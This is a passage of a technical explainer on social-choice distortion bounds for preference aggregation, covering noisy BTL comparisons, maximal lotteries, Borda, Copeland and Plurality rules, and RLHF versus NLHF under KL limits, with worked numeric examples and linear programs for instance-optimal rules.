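The distortion factor rises with β, so the guarantee gets worse as people answer more reliably. This happens because reliable answers show which option a person prefers but hide how much they prefer it. For example, one person might prefer x to y by 0.1 and another by 1. The table shows how far each person's probability of picking x exceeds 50%.

| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Ratio |
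|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 23.1 points | 9.3 |
| 5 | 12.2 points | 49.3 points | 4.0 |
| 10 | 23.1 points | 50.0 points | 2.2 |
| 20 | 38.1 points | 50.0 points | 1.3 |

The second person cares ten times as much as the first and, at β = 1, moves the win rate 9.3 times as far, so people count in the win rate almost in proportion to how much they care. At β = 5 the ratio is only 4.03. Dividing 10 by 4.03 gives 2.48, the factor by which a exceeded the other options in the first example. As β grows, the ratio approaches 1, and everyone's answers come to carry the same weight.

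We can also think of a person as picking x whenever u(x) − u(y) exceeds a random threshold, drawn afresh for each comparison. In the BTL model, the thresholds follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero, which is narrower when β is larger. If they were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability of picking x would be exactly (1 + u(x) − u(y))/2, and we could recover differences in average utility from win rates without error. When β is small, the thresholds are spread almost evenly over the range of possible gaps. When β is large, nearly all of them lie close to zero, so a gap of 0.5 exceeds almost as many thresholds as a gap of 1.

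Noise has this effect only if it acts before the choice. Randomly flipping a tenth of the answers after they are recorded would move every win rate the same proportion of the way towards 50%, without adding information.

Alipour and Goyal compare their game between an adversary and nature to smoothed analysis in computer science. Smoothed analysis usually evaluates an algorithm on the input after nature has added noise. Here, that would mean measuring welfare by the utilities people perceive when they choose. The distortion results use the underlying utilities instead. In a large population the distinction matters little, because errors in perception average out and each option has almost the same average utility by either measure.

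Noise also has a drawback, since the finite-sample term 4ε/β grows as β falls. In the case with four options and 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the average utility guaranteed with 95% confidence is 0.36 at β = 0.5, 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 5. With more data, the best value of β moves closer to zero.

Simulations based on ratings fit this pattern, but the effect is small. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and from a language model's ratings of six answers to one question under sixteen personas. It then trained NLHF with a KL limit and measured distortion separately for several groups. For the coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.27 at β = 4 and 1.28 without noise. For the answers, it averaged 1.32 at β = 4 and 1.36 without noise. The theory gives no guarantee without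 noise, so these populations are much more favourable than the worst case.

### Few options and several answers per person

The maximal lottery is optimal only when there are many options. With two options, it picks whichever wins more often. At β = 5, that option can win 50.1% of comparisons even though the other's average utility is about 2.5 times as high. Tossing a coin gives a better guarantee, because it always yields at least half of the best average utility. Picking uniformly among m options guarantees at least 1/m of the best average utility, so the maximal lottery has the better guarantee only when m exceeds its distortion factor. At β = 10, that requires at least six options. As β grows without limit, the lower bound on distortion for m options approaches m, which matches the earlier result that no rule improves on order m when rankings are noiseless.

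The lower bound for all methods also requires that each person makes only one comparison. With two or more, someone who picks *a* over one option is more likely to pick it over another, and an elaborate rule could use these correlations to find *a*. Gölz and colleagues therefore prove a narrower result for this case. They slightly raise the value that the majority gives to the other options, so that *a* becomes a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option in a majority of comparisons. In the first example, raising this value from 0.100 to 0.101 lowers *a*'s win rate to 49.9%, but *a* is still 2.46 times as good as the others.

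Here the best option, a, loses every majority comparison, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Avoiding such an option is usually considered desirable in a voting rule, but any rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m almost never chooses a, so its distortion is at least the same factor. Maximal lotteries, RLHF and NLHF all satisfy this condition. A similar argument covers rules that pick a Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

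Asking the same person repeatedly doesn't fully solve the problem either. For any fixed number of repetitions, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that give the same distribution of answers but whose average utilities rank the options in opposite orders.

Randomness is important for reaching the optimal distortion. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large β, any deterministic rule that uses only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least nearly (5/8)β. This class includes every deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each majority comparison. The maximal lottery, a randomized rule, has a distortion close to β/2, so the worst-case distortion of these deterministic rules is at least about 25% higher.

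## How do the usual aggregation rules compare?

With many options, the maximal lottery has the best possible guarantee, but few systems use it. RLHF and chatbot leaderboards fit one set of BTL scores to everyone's answers, and many elections count only first choices. For large β, the worst-case distortion of fitting BTL scores is about twice that of the maximal lottery, and rules that rely on first choices can do far worse.

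### Fitting one set of scores ranks options by Borda score

Suppose the system draws both options in each pair independently from a distribution μ. The Borda score B(x) is the average win rate of x against an option drawn from μ, counting x against itself as a tie. The Borda rule picks the option with the highest Borda score.

Now fit a single score r(x) to each option, although people differ and no set of scores may reproduce all the win rates. With unlimited data, the log-likelihood per comparison is the sum of μ(x)μ(y)p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all x and y. Its derivative with respect to r(x) is proportional to

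Σ_y μ(y)[p(x, y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))].

At the maximum this is zero for every option, so B(x) = Σ_y μ(y)σ(r(x) − r(y)). This is the earlier condition that expected wins equal actual wins, and it holds even when the model is wrong.

Let f(t) = Σ_y μ(y)σ(t − r(y)). Then B(x) = f(r(x)), and f is the same increasing function for every option because all options face opponents from the same distribution. So one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that RLHF without a KL penalty therefore puts all of the policy's probability on the Borda winner.

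The proof assumes that each option's score can be set independently. Halpern and colleagues explain that when scores must be linear in known features, the fitted scores can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second.

### Two bounds on Borda's distortion

As in the previous section, W(x) is the average utility of x, W(μ) is the average utility of a random draw from μ, and s = σ(β) − 1/2. Let D = (β/4)/s be the distortion factor of the maximal lottery, x̂ the Borda winner, and x* the option with the highest average utility.

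Gölz and colleagues apply the linearization lemma to both options:

B(x̂) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)W(x̂) − sW(μ),

B(x*) − 1/2 ≥ sW(x*) − (β/4)W(μ).

The average Borda score is 1/2, so the winner x̂ scores at least 1/2, and the first line gives W(μ) ≤ D·W(x̂). The winner also scores at least as high as x*, so combining the two lines and substituting the bound on W(μ) gives W(x*) ≤ D²·W(x̂). For large β, D² is close to β²/4.

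Alipour and Goyal lose less by comparing both options with an imaginary option that everyone values at 0. Let Z be that option's Borda score. Since σ(βt) never rises faster than β/4 per unit of t, B(x̂) is at most Z + (β/4)W(x̂). For a lower bound on B(x*), take a person with utility u for x* and v for an opponent. Replacing the imaginary option with x* raises the probability of beating that opponent by at least s(u − v). If u is at least v, this follows from the chord under the curve, and otherwise s(u − v) is negative while the probability can't fall. Averaging over people and opponents, B(x*) is at least Z + s(W(x*) − W(μ)). Because B(x̂) ≥ B(x*),

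(β/4)W(x̂) ≥ s(W(x*) − W(μ)).

The chord also shows that Z is at most 1/2 − sW(μ). Since B(x̂) is at least 1/2,

(β/4)W(x̂) ≥ sW(μ).

Adding the two inequalities removes W(μ) and leaves W(x*) ≤ 2D·W(x̂). The new bound is therefore 2D, or β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). (Alipour and Goyal treat two cases instead of adding. One printed line in the first case is off by a factor of 2, but the theorem is correct.)

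The older bound, D², is smaller than the newer bound, 2D, when D is below 2, which happens when β is below about 3.83. The table lists the smaller of the two next to a lower bound from Gölz and colleagues that approaches β as β grows.

| β | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

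### A population that misleads the fit

The lower bound uses three groups of people and three options. Here is a version for β = 5.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.087 |

Option b beats a in 50.2% of comparisons, c beats b in 50.7%, and a beats c in 57.7%. If the system draws all three pairs equally often, a has the highest Borda score and the fit ranks it first.

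Now suppose the system draws b 96% of the time and a and c 2% of the time each. Borda scores depend almost entirely on win rates against b, and c beats b slightly more often than a does. The fit ranks c first, with a Borda score of 50.5% against 49.9% for a, although a is 3.1 times as good as c on average.

Drawing all options equally often doesn't prevent this. If the system has 50 options and 48 of them are near-copies of b, the Borda scores are the same as before. Chatbots often give many versions of the same answer, so this is a practical concern for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share one weight, but the designer must decide how to measure closeness.

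The maximal lottery uses only the three win rates, so the sampling frequencies don't affect it. It picks b 89% of the time, a 8% and c 3%, for an average utility of 0.20.

### Copeland and rules based on first choices

Other voting rules need more than single comparisons, so Alipour and Goyal let each person submit a full ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person chooses option x for first place with probability proportional to e^(βu(x)), then chooses second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. The probability that one option ranks above another is then the same as in the BTL model. The table gives the results for unlimited data and m options.

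| Rule | Distortion, at least | Distortion, at most | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Close to β for large β | β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) | Depends on which opponents appear most |
| Copeland | Close to β for large β | β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) | Ignores the size of each majority |
| Plurality | About min(e^β, m)/2 − 1 | The smaller of e^(2β)/β and me^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1 | Similar options split first places |
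| Plurality Veto | (β ln m)/6, for moderate β | No bound given | Last places count too heavily |
| Random Dictator | Close to m for large β | me^β | Ignores compromises |

**Copeland** picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. Developers sometimes apply it unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many replace several people's labels for a pair with the majority's choice before fitting BTL scores, and the fit then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win.

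If the Copeland winner doesn't beat x* directly, it must beat some option y that beats x*, since otherwise x* would have won more contests. Replacing the random opponent in the Borda proof with y gives the same bound, 2D. Applying the two-option bound twice, from x* to y and from y to the winner, also gives a bound of D². The upper bounds in the earlier table therefore hold for Copeland too.

Copeland's rule can also fail on the population in the last example. Each option wins one contest, so the tie-breaking order decides, and c may win. The rule counts only wins, so it ignores that option a beats c by a far wider margin than in either of the other two contests.

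**Plurality** picks the option with the most first places. Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 options. A minority of 1.7% values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and the other 99 at 1. The minority's option gets 1.03% of first places and each of the others gets 1.00%. Plurality therefore picks the minority's option, although each of the others has 58 times its average utility.

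**Plurality Veto** gives each option one token for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a token from their lowest-ranked option that still has one, and the option with the last token wins. This handles split votes better, but an option that many people rank last can lose all its tokens, even if those people only slightly prefer the alternatives.

Plurality Veto can reject an option with about ten times the average utility of any other. Suppose β = 10 and there are m = 400 options. Half the people value option x at 0 and every other option at 0.033. Each person in the other half values x at 0.5, six randomly chosen other options at 1, and the rest at 0. Option x comes first in about 0.15% of rankings and last in about 0.6%, so it loses. The lower bound of (β ln m)/6 exceeds β only with more than about 400 options, so with fewer it doesn't show that Plurality Veto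 is worse than Borda or Copeland. A variant that first removes options with very few first places has the same lower bound.

**Random Dictator** picks the first choice of a randomly drawn person. Suppose each of 99 equal groups values its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.8 and everything else at 0. The compromise is the best choice, with an average value of 0.8, while each group's favourite averages only about 0.01. At β = 5, noise puts the compromise first in 18% of rankings, and the distortion is 5. It rises to 33 at β = 20 and to 79 without noise. Choosing uniformly at random, which ignores the votes, guarantees a distortion of at most m, and Random Dictator's worst case is hardly better.

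### Why rounding win rates costs more

The previous section gave a (5/8)β lower bound for deterministic rules that use rounded win rates. The proof again relies on a cycle of three options.

For small g and large β, the following population makes a beat c, c beat b and b beat a, each in a share of about 1/2 + g of comparisons. A share 6g of people value a at just under 1, b at 1 and c at 0. Another share 4g value a at 1, b at 0 and c at 16g/β. Everyone else values a and b at 0 and c at 16g/β. The average utility is about 10g for a and 16g/β for c, so a is about (5/8)β times as good as c.

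If g is small enough, all three win rates round to the same value, and the rule's input is a symmetric cycle. The rule must still pick one option, and an adversary can arrange the utilities so that this option is c. The maximal lottery picks each option a third of the time, so it gets at least a third of the best average utility in this case. Copeland's lower bound is higher, near β, because the adversary doesn't have to make the three margins equal.

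Alipour and Goyal leave open what the best deterministic rule can achieve when it uses exact win rates or full rankings.

### Without noise, the order is reversed

The classical theory assumes that people rank options exactly by utility, and usually that each person's utilities sum to 1. Anshelevich and colleagues give a short proof that Plurality then has a distortion of order m², where m is the number of options. The winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m², while no option can have an average utility above 1.

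No deterministic rule can improve on this order. Suppose m − 2 options split the first places equally and the remaining two split the second places. If a rule picks one of the m − 2, the few people who rank it first may value all options at 1/m. If it picks one of the remaining two, most of the people who rank it second may value only their first choice. In both cases the winner's average utility can be about 1/m², while another option's is about 1/4.

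Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion in this theory. Suppose a, b and d are each the favourite of a third of the people, and everyone ranks c second. Both rules pick c, because it beats each of the others by two to one. But each person may value their favourite at 0.999 and c at 0.001. The average utility is then 0.333 for each favourite and 0.001 for c, and the ratio between them grows without limit as the value placed on c approaches zero.

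Noise removes this problem. At β = 5, people who value c at 0.001 and another option at 0 choose between them almost at random, so c wins only about 34% of comparisons with each of the others, and neither rule picks it.

The two theories also scale utilities differently. The upper bounds for Borda and Copeland still hold under the classical restriction that utilities sum to 1, so noise alone is enough to make their distortion finite. But the Plurality example depends on people who value 99 options at 1 each, which that restriction forbids, so it doesn't show that Plurality does worse than Borda when people are noisy and their utilities sum to 1.

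### When utilities are distances

In the metric version of the problem, people and options are points in a space, and the distance from a person to an option measures how bad that option is for them. Distortion is the average distance to the chosen option divided by the smallest average distance to any option. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which links people's preferences. As Gölz and colleagues point out, if one person is close to both x and y, anyone else close to x must also be fairly close to y. People's opinions of chatbot answers need not follow this pattern.

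Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise to this model. They require choice probabilities to stay the same when all distances double, which rules out the usual exponential formula. Instead, they give each option a Plackett–Luce strength of 1/distance^θ, where a larger θ means less noise. At θ = 2, a person picks an option at distance 1 over one at distance 2 with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the probability is the same for distances of 10 and 20.

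| Rule | Distortion without noise | Distortion at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Bounded for all m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Order m |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | At least order m^(1/3) |
| Random Dictator | 3 | At least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |

At θ = 2, the majority's choice between two options has at most √2 times the cost of the other. A chain of at most two majority wins links the Copeland winner to the best option, so the Copeland winner's cost is at most √2 × √2 = 2 times the best option's.

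Random Dictator gets worse because many poor options together receive a large share of first places. Suppose everyone is at distance 0.1 from the best option and at distance 1 from each of 100 others. The best option has a strength of 100, and so do the others combined, so each person ranks the best option first only half the time. Random Dictator's average distance is 0.55, which is 5.5 times the minimum. Copeland picks the best option because it wins 99% of its comparisons with each of the others. Without noise, both rules would pick it.

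Copeland and Borda have the same upper bound when utilities lie between 0 and 1, but their distortion differs in the metric model. For θ above 2, Borda's distortion grows like m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4, while Goyal and Sarmasarkar bound Copeland's by a constant that doesn't depend on m.

### Leaderboards for language models

In 2025, Gölz and colleagues applied their results to Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena. Here the options are models, and each "person" is a user together with a prompt, because the same user may prefer different models for coding and for poetry. The leaderboard ranked models by fitting one BTL score to each, which would have given the Borda ranking if it had drawn pairs independently. In that case, for large β, the top model could be about β times worse on average than another model on the list. At β = 5, the worst-case ratio is between 3.48 and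 5.07.

However, the leaderboard did not draw pairs independently. It showed new and highly ranked models more often. When the choice of one model affects the choice of its opponent, models face different opponents. The function f is then no longer the same for all models, so the proof that fitted scores follow Borda scores fails. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then be unbounded at any fixed β.

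Their construction is a chain of options in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. It uses three groups of equal size. At each step, the group that likes the current option most values the next one at 0, and the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group loses. The chain starts like this at β = 5.

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate over the previous option |
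|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted scores rise along the chain and the last option ranks first. The first option would beat the fourth in 56% of direct comparisons, but the data contain almost none of these. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of the last option slowly tends to zero. At β = 5, the chain must have more than 200 options before the first is ten times as good as the last.

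These losses are possible, but Gölz and colleagues did not estimate the average utility of any real model or test whether the leaderboard's sampling resembled such a chain. They suggest studying Copeland and maximal lotteries as alternatives. Both rules use a separate win rate for each pair, so showing some pairs more often makes those win rates more precise without changing what the ranking converges to, provided every pair eventually gets enough comparisons.

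## What changes when the trained model must stay close to a reference model?

The results on aggregation rules assume that the system can pick any option, but developers of language models usually keep the trained policy close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that this restriction can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially in β, while NLHF keeps the best possible factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference policy gives.

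### Which policies are within reach

A KL limit τ allows only policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most τ. (Earlier sections used τ for the weight on a KL penalty. In this section τ is the limit, and λ is the weight.)

A KL divergence limit of log 2, or about 0.69, is just enough to let a policy put all its probability on an option that the reference policy picks half the time. The same limit allows much less probability on rare options. If the reference policy picks an option once in ten billion draws, no policy within this limit can pick it more than about 3.7% of the time.

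The trained model may therefore be unable to choose the best option often. Suppose only one option has much value and the reference policy almost never picks it. Every policy within the KL limit then has an average utility near zero, even the one a developer would choose if they knew everyone's utilities. Comparing a method with the best option would count the effect of the KL limit as a failure of the method. Gölz and colleagues instead compare each method with the best policy within the same limit, and take the worst case over populations, reference policies and limits.

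A large enough limit allows every policy, so the earlier lower bounds still apply.

### A penalty and a limit give equivalent guarantees

In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the average reward instead of setting a limit. Suppose the policy that maximises this penalised reward has a divergence of 0.5. Any policy with a higher average reward and a divergence of at most 0.5 would also have a higher penalised reward, so no such policy exists. The maximising policy is therefore also optimal under a limit of 0.5. Conversely, every limit has a matching weight λ, its Lagrange multiplier. The same equivalence holds for NLHF when the penalty applies to both players in its game.

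The guarantee for a penalised policy is relative to policies at least as close to the reference policy. A strong penalty therefore weakens the benchmark as well as the policy, so Gölz and colleagues fix the limit on distance from the reference policy in advance when they define distortion. If the benchmark depended on how far each method moved, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect distortion of 1, because it would be compared only with itself.

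DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because both methods produce the same policy when they use the same weight λ. The scores implied by DPO's policy maximise the same BTL likelihood as RLHF's scores, whether the answers came from one person or many.

If nothing keeps the trained model close to the reference model, only the order of the scores matters. With a limit or a penalty, the reference model's probabilities and the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can turn a small error in the scores into a large shift in probability. For two options that the reference model picks equally often, a score gap of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 when the penalty weight λ is 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 when λ is 0.01.

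### How RLHF's distortion becomes exponential

Gölz and colleagues construct a population for which RLHF scores the worse of two options slightly higher, and a reference policy that puts little probability on any other option. Here is a version for β = 10.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

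Option a has 500 times the average utility of b. Both almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.0245% of comparisons versus 0.0223%).

This happens because the BTL curve is nearly flat when one option is far better than another. The majority picks a over c 0.0123% of the time and b over c 0.0045% of the time, so its preference for a over b adds less than 0.008 percentage points to a's win rate. The minority picks b over c almost always and a over c half the time, which adds 0.01 percentage points to b's win rate and puts b ahead.

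In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. The fit can rank b above a only if these comparisons are extremely rare. If the system draws both options in each comparison independently, c must appear more than about 10,500 times as often as a and b together. As c's share rises further, b's lead over a in fitted score approaches 0.094, and c's score is about 8.3 above b's.

Without a KL limit, RLHF would pick c, the best option, so its ranking of a and b wouldn't matter. But suppose the KL limit is log 2, and the reference policy picks c with a tiny probability ε and otherwise picks a and b equally often. The limit then allows nearly any mixture of a and b but very little of c. The best allowed policy moves almost all the probability to a, while RLHF moves it to b.

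Moving probability to c improves welfare, and only an extremely small ε prevents RLHF from doing it. The score gap between c and b is nearly 90 times the gap between b and a, so RLHF gains much more reward by moving probability to c than by moving it between a and b. The table gives RLHF's policy and its distortion for this population when a and b are so rare in the comparisons that the gap between their scores is the full 0.094.

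| Reference probability of c | RLHF's probability of a | RLHF's probability of b | Best average utility divided by RLHF's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 43% | 53% | 1.3 |
| 10^−50 | 22% | 77% | 3.6 |
| 10^−100 | 7% | 92% | 11 |
| 10^−200 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 112 |
| 10^−400 | below 0.01% | above 99.99% | 490 |

The ratio also depends on the exact limit. Moving all the probability to b uses up a limit of log 2, but a limit of 1 leaves room for RLHF to raise the probability of c, which lowers the ratio in the last row from 490 to 186. The full proof uses a limit of 1 and makes ε as small as necessary.

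A single text answer can have a probability this small. If each word of a 300-word answer has a probability of 1/3 given the words before it, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−143. But c would have to stand for every version of an answer, and nearly all the comparisons would have to include it. That could only happen if the compared answers came from a source very different from the reference model, such as human writers or another model.

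In the general construction, the minority makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population, and the majority's utility for a is 1/β. The construction uses at least 4e^β copies of c and draws all options equally often, which has the same effect as drawing a single c very often. As ε approaches zero, RLHF's distortion on this population approaches e^β/(10β).

| β | This construction with a KL limit | RLHF without a limit, at most |
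|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 220 | 10 |
| 15 | 21,800 | 15 |

At β = 5, this construction gives a weaker bound than the earlier one, which didn't limit the distance from the reference model and gave a distortion of at least 3.48. The exponential growth matters only when β is larger, meaning that people answer more reliably.

The failure also takes a very large amount of data to appear. In the example with β = 10, c must be compared with each of the other options about 3.9 million times before the difference between win rates of 0.0245% and 0.0223% reaches two standard errors. Fewer than one comparison in 10,000 includes a, so the system would need about 40 billion comparisons in total. A real system with this population would be unlikely to rank a and b reliably.

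### Why NLHF keeps the optimal factor

A KL limit restricts both players in NLHF's win-rate game to policies sufficiently close to the reference model. The game is still symmetric and zero-sum, so the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The linearization lemma then gives the same distortion factor as for the maximal lottery.

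The proof requires the set of allowed policies to be closed and convex (any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed), so that an equilibrium exists. It doesn't use the size of the limit or any property of the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues point out that the same guarantee therefore holds for other measures of distance, such as the χ² divergence.

In the example, NLHF uses the direct win rate of a over b, and the limit leaves those two options with almost all the probability. When ε is 10^−10, NLHF picks a 99.8% of the time. The best allowed policy has 1.06 times the average utility of NLHF's policy because it picks a less often and c more often. For the smaller values of ε in the table, this ratio rounds to 1.00.

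This advantage also depends on plentiful data. If the system draws a and b equally often, RLHF ranks b above a only when c is so common that at most one comparison in 220 million is between a and b. A billion comparisons would include at most about five of these, too few to show reliably which option people prefer. For the same reason, the earlier finite-sample bound weakens as the rarest option becomes rarer in the data. NLHF's optimal factor holds for any comparison distribution, but the amount of data needed to make it useful depends heavily on that distribution.

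### When the comparisons match the reference policy

The exponential example relies on a reference policy that almost never produces c, even though most comparisons involve it. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers have the same distribution as the reference policy, as when developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model. For that case they had only the earlier lower bound of about β for large β. An upper bound is hard to prove because, under a KL limit, the proof must control the sizes of the fitted scores as well as their order.

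For RLHF with reward clipping, which restricts the fitted scores to a set range before training the policy on them, Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on distortion across several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In a case they describe as representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant.

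The dependence on B is mild because B is a logarithm. If the most mismatched answers appear in the comparison data a thousand times as often as the reference policy produces them, B is 6.9, and it only doubles if they appear a million times as often. In the example with β = 10, B is at least 23 when ε is 10^−10 and at least 921 when ε is 10^−400, so βB is at least 230 and 9,210, respectively. The corresponding distortions in the table, 1.3 and 490, are far below these values.

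The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF has no guarantee better than exponential in β when there is no limit on how much the comparison distribution and the reference policy can differ. Oko and colleagues show that, under their conditions, limiting that difference rules out the exponential worst case.

Those conditions matter because a bound of order βB can't hold for unclipped RLHF at every KL limit. A counterexample is the same construction with β = 20, a minority of nine people in a billion, a majority that values a at 0.05, and a reference probability of e^(−3,000) for c. With a KL limit of exactly log 2, the best allowed policy has about 1.6 million times the average utility of RLHF's policy, while βB is 60,000. As β grows, B has to grow only like β² in this construction, but the distortion grows exponentially. The bound must therefore depend on the clipping,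 on the strength of the penalty, or on both.

Clipping can help in the example, depending on the range. If clipping raised every score more than 8 below c's to exactly 8 below it, a and b would have equal scores. RLHF would then pick them equally often, and its distortion would be about 2 for very small ε. Clipping would change nothing if the range contained all three scores.

The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares RLHF's guarantee with the best guarantee that any method can give. At β = 10, that best guarantee is only 20% of the best average utility, and the unspecified constant could lower the figure further. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's summary for general readers, which states that RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model when the two distributions match.

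Developers who keep collecting comparisons during training introduce some mismatch, because the later answers come from updated policies. The penalty limits this mismatch by keeping each answer's probability within a factor of e^(κ/λ) of its reference probability, where κ is the range of the fitted scores, so B is at most κ/λ. With κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, B could be as large as 100. At β = 10, βB could then reach 1,000, which would make the guarantee too weak to be useful, although the actual mismatch may be much smaller.

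Matching how often each answer appears to the reference policy is also not enough to bound RLHF's distortion if the system doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently. In the chain of options from the leaderboard example, each option's share of the data is within about a factor of two of its probability under a uniform reference policy, yet unclipped RLHF has unbounded distortion. NLHF's distortion stays within its usual factor there.

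## How can the worst case be computed for one particular data set?

A distortion bound covers every data set a rule might receive, but a decision-maker has only one, which may rule out the populations that make the bound large. For example, if everyone ranks the same option first, picking that option is best whatever the utilities are. Yet the best distortion a rule can guarantee over all noiseless rankings is of order √m for m options, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* gives a rule that achieves it.

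For each lottery over the options, the instance-optimal rule finds the utilities that fit the data and maximize the ratio of the best option's utility to the lottery's expected utility. It then chooses the lottery with the smallest worst-case ratio, so its guarantee on every data set is at least as good as any other rule's.

### Linear programs for noiseless rankings

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computes this rule when n people rank m options without noise and each person's utilities sum to 1. A lottery π has a distortion of at most ρ if W(x) − ρW(π) ≤ 0 for every option x and all utilities that fit the rankings. The left side is a sum over people, so an adversary can choose the worst utilities for each person separately.

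The adversary needs to consider only m possible sets of utilities for each person, one for each r from 1 to m, in which the person values their top r options at 1/r each and the rest at 0. Any other utilities that fit the ranking are a weighted average of these, and the value of a linear expression at a weighted average never exceeds its largest value at the points averaged.

Suppose 60% of people rank A above B and 40% rank B above A. B does best relative to A when A's supporters value both options at 1/2 and B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. The average utilities are then 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so always picking A has a distortion of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. A does best relative to B when A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0 and B's supporters value both at 1/2, which makes the averages 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Picking A with probability 0.568 and B otherwise gives a ratio of 1.48 in both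 cases, which is the lowest distortion any lottery can achieve.

To find such a lottery in general, let q(x) = ρπ(x), and let t_i(x) be an upper bound on person i's contribution to W(x) − ρW(π), divided by no common factor. The linear program minimises the sum of all q(x), subject to q(x) ≥ 0 and

t_i(x) ≥ (1/r)[1 if x is in i's top r, otherwise 0] − (1/r)(sum of q over i's top r), for every i, x and r,

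sum over i of t_i(x) ≤ 0, for every x.

The minimum is the distortion, and dividing each q(x) by it gives the lottery. In the example, q is 0.84 for A and 0.64 for B, so the distortion is their sum, 1.48. Using q keeps the program linear because it avoids multiplying the two unknowns ρ and π(x).

This version has on the order of nm² constraints. Ebadian and colleagues reduce this to order nm by storing running maxima over r, so that the program doesn't repeat the same comparisons for every option. An earlier program, published by Boutilier and colleagues in 2015, has order nm² variables and constraints. On 7,742 real sets of rankings, the new program took 9 seconds on average, while the old one took 218 seconds, not counting 20 cases that it failed to finish within an hour.

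Computing the distortion of a given lottery is easier still. Ebadian and colleagues do it without a linear program, in time of order nm log(nm). For any proposed ratio ρ, they find each person's worst utilities in one pass through the rankings and check whether the distortion exceeds ρ. They then find the exact distortion by binary search over the values of ρ at which those utilities change.

### The worst case over all data sets is harder to compute

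To find a rule's overall distortion, the adversary must choose the rankings as well as the utilities. The rankings determine the lottery, so the program multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities and is no longer convex. Ebadian and colleagues solve it for rules that give points for each position in a ranking and pick options with probability proportional to their points. They show that the worst case for m options needs at most 2^m − 2 kinds of people, which is 30 for five options, the most their solver can handle. They conjecture that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP.

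| Rule | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lottery rule, at least | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.30 |
| Best rule of this kind | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.47 |
| Harmonic: 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... points | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.68 |
| Golden Rule: harmonic plus a bonus for every option | 1.71 | 2.28 | 3.17 |
| Best deterministic points rule found | 3.00 | 5.50 | 11.42 |

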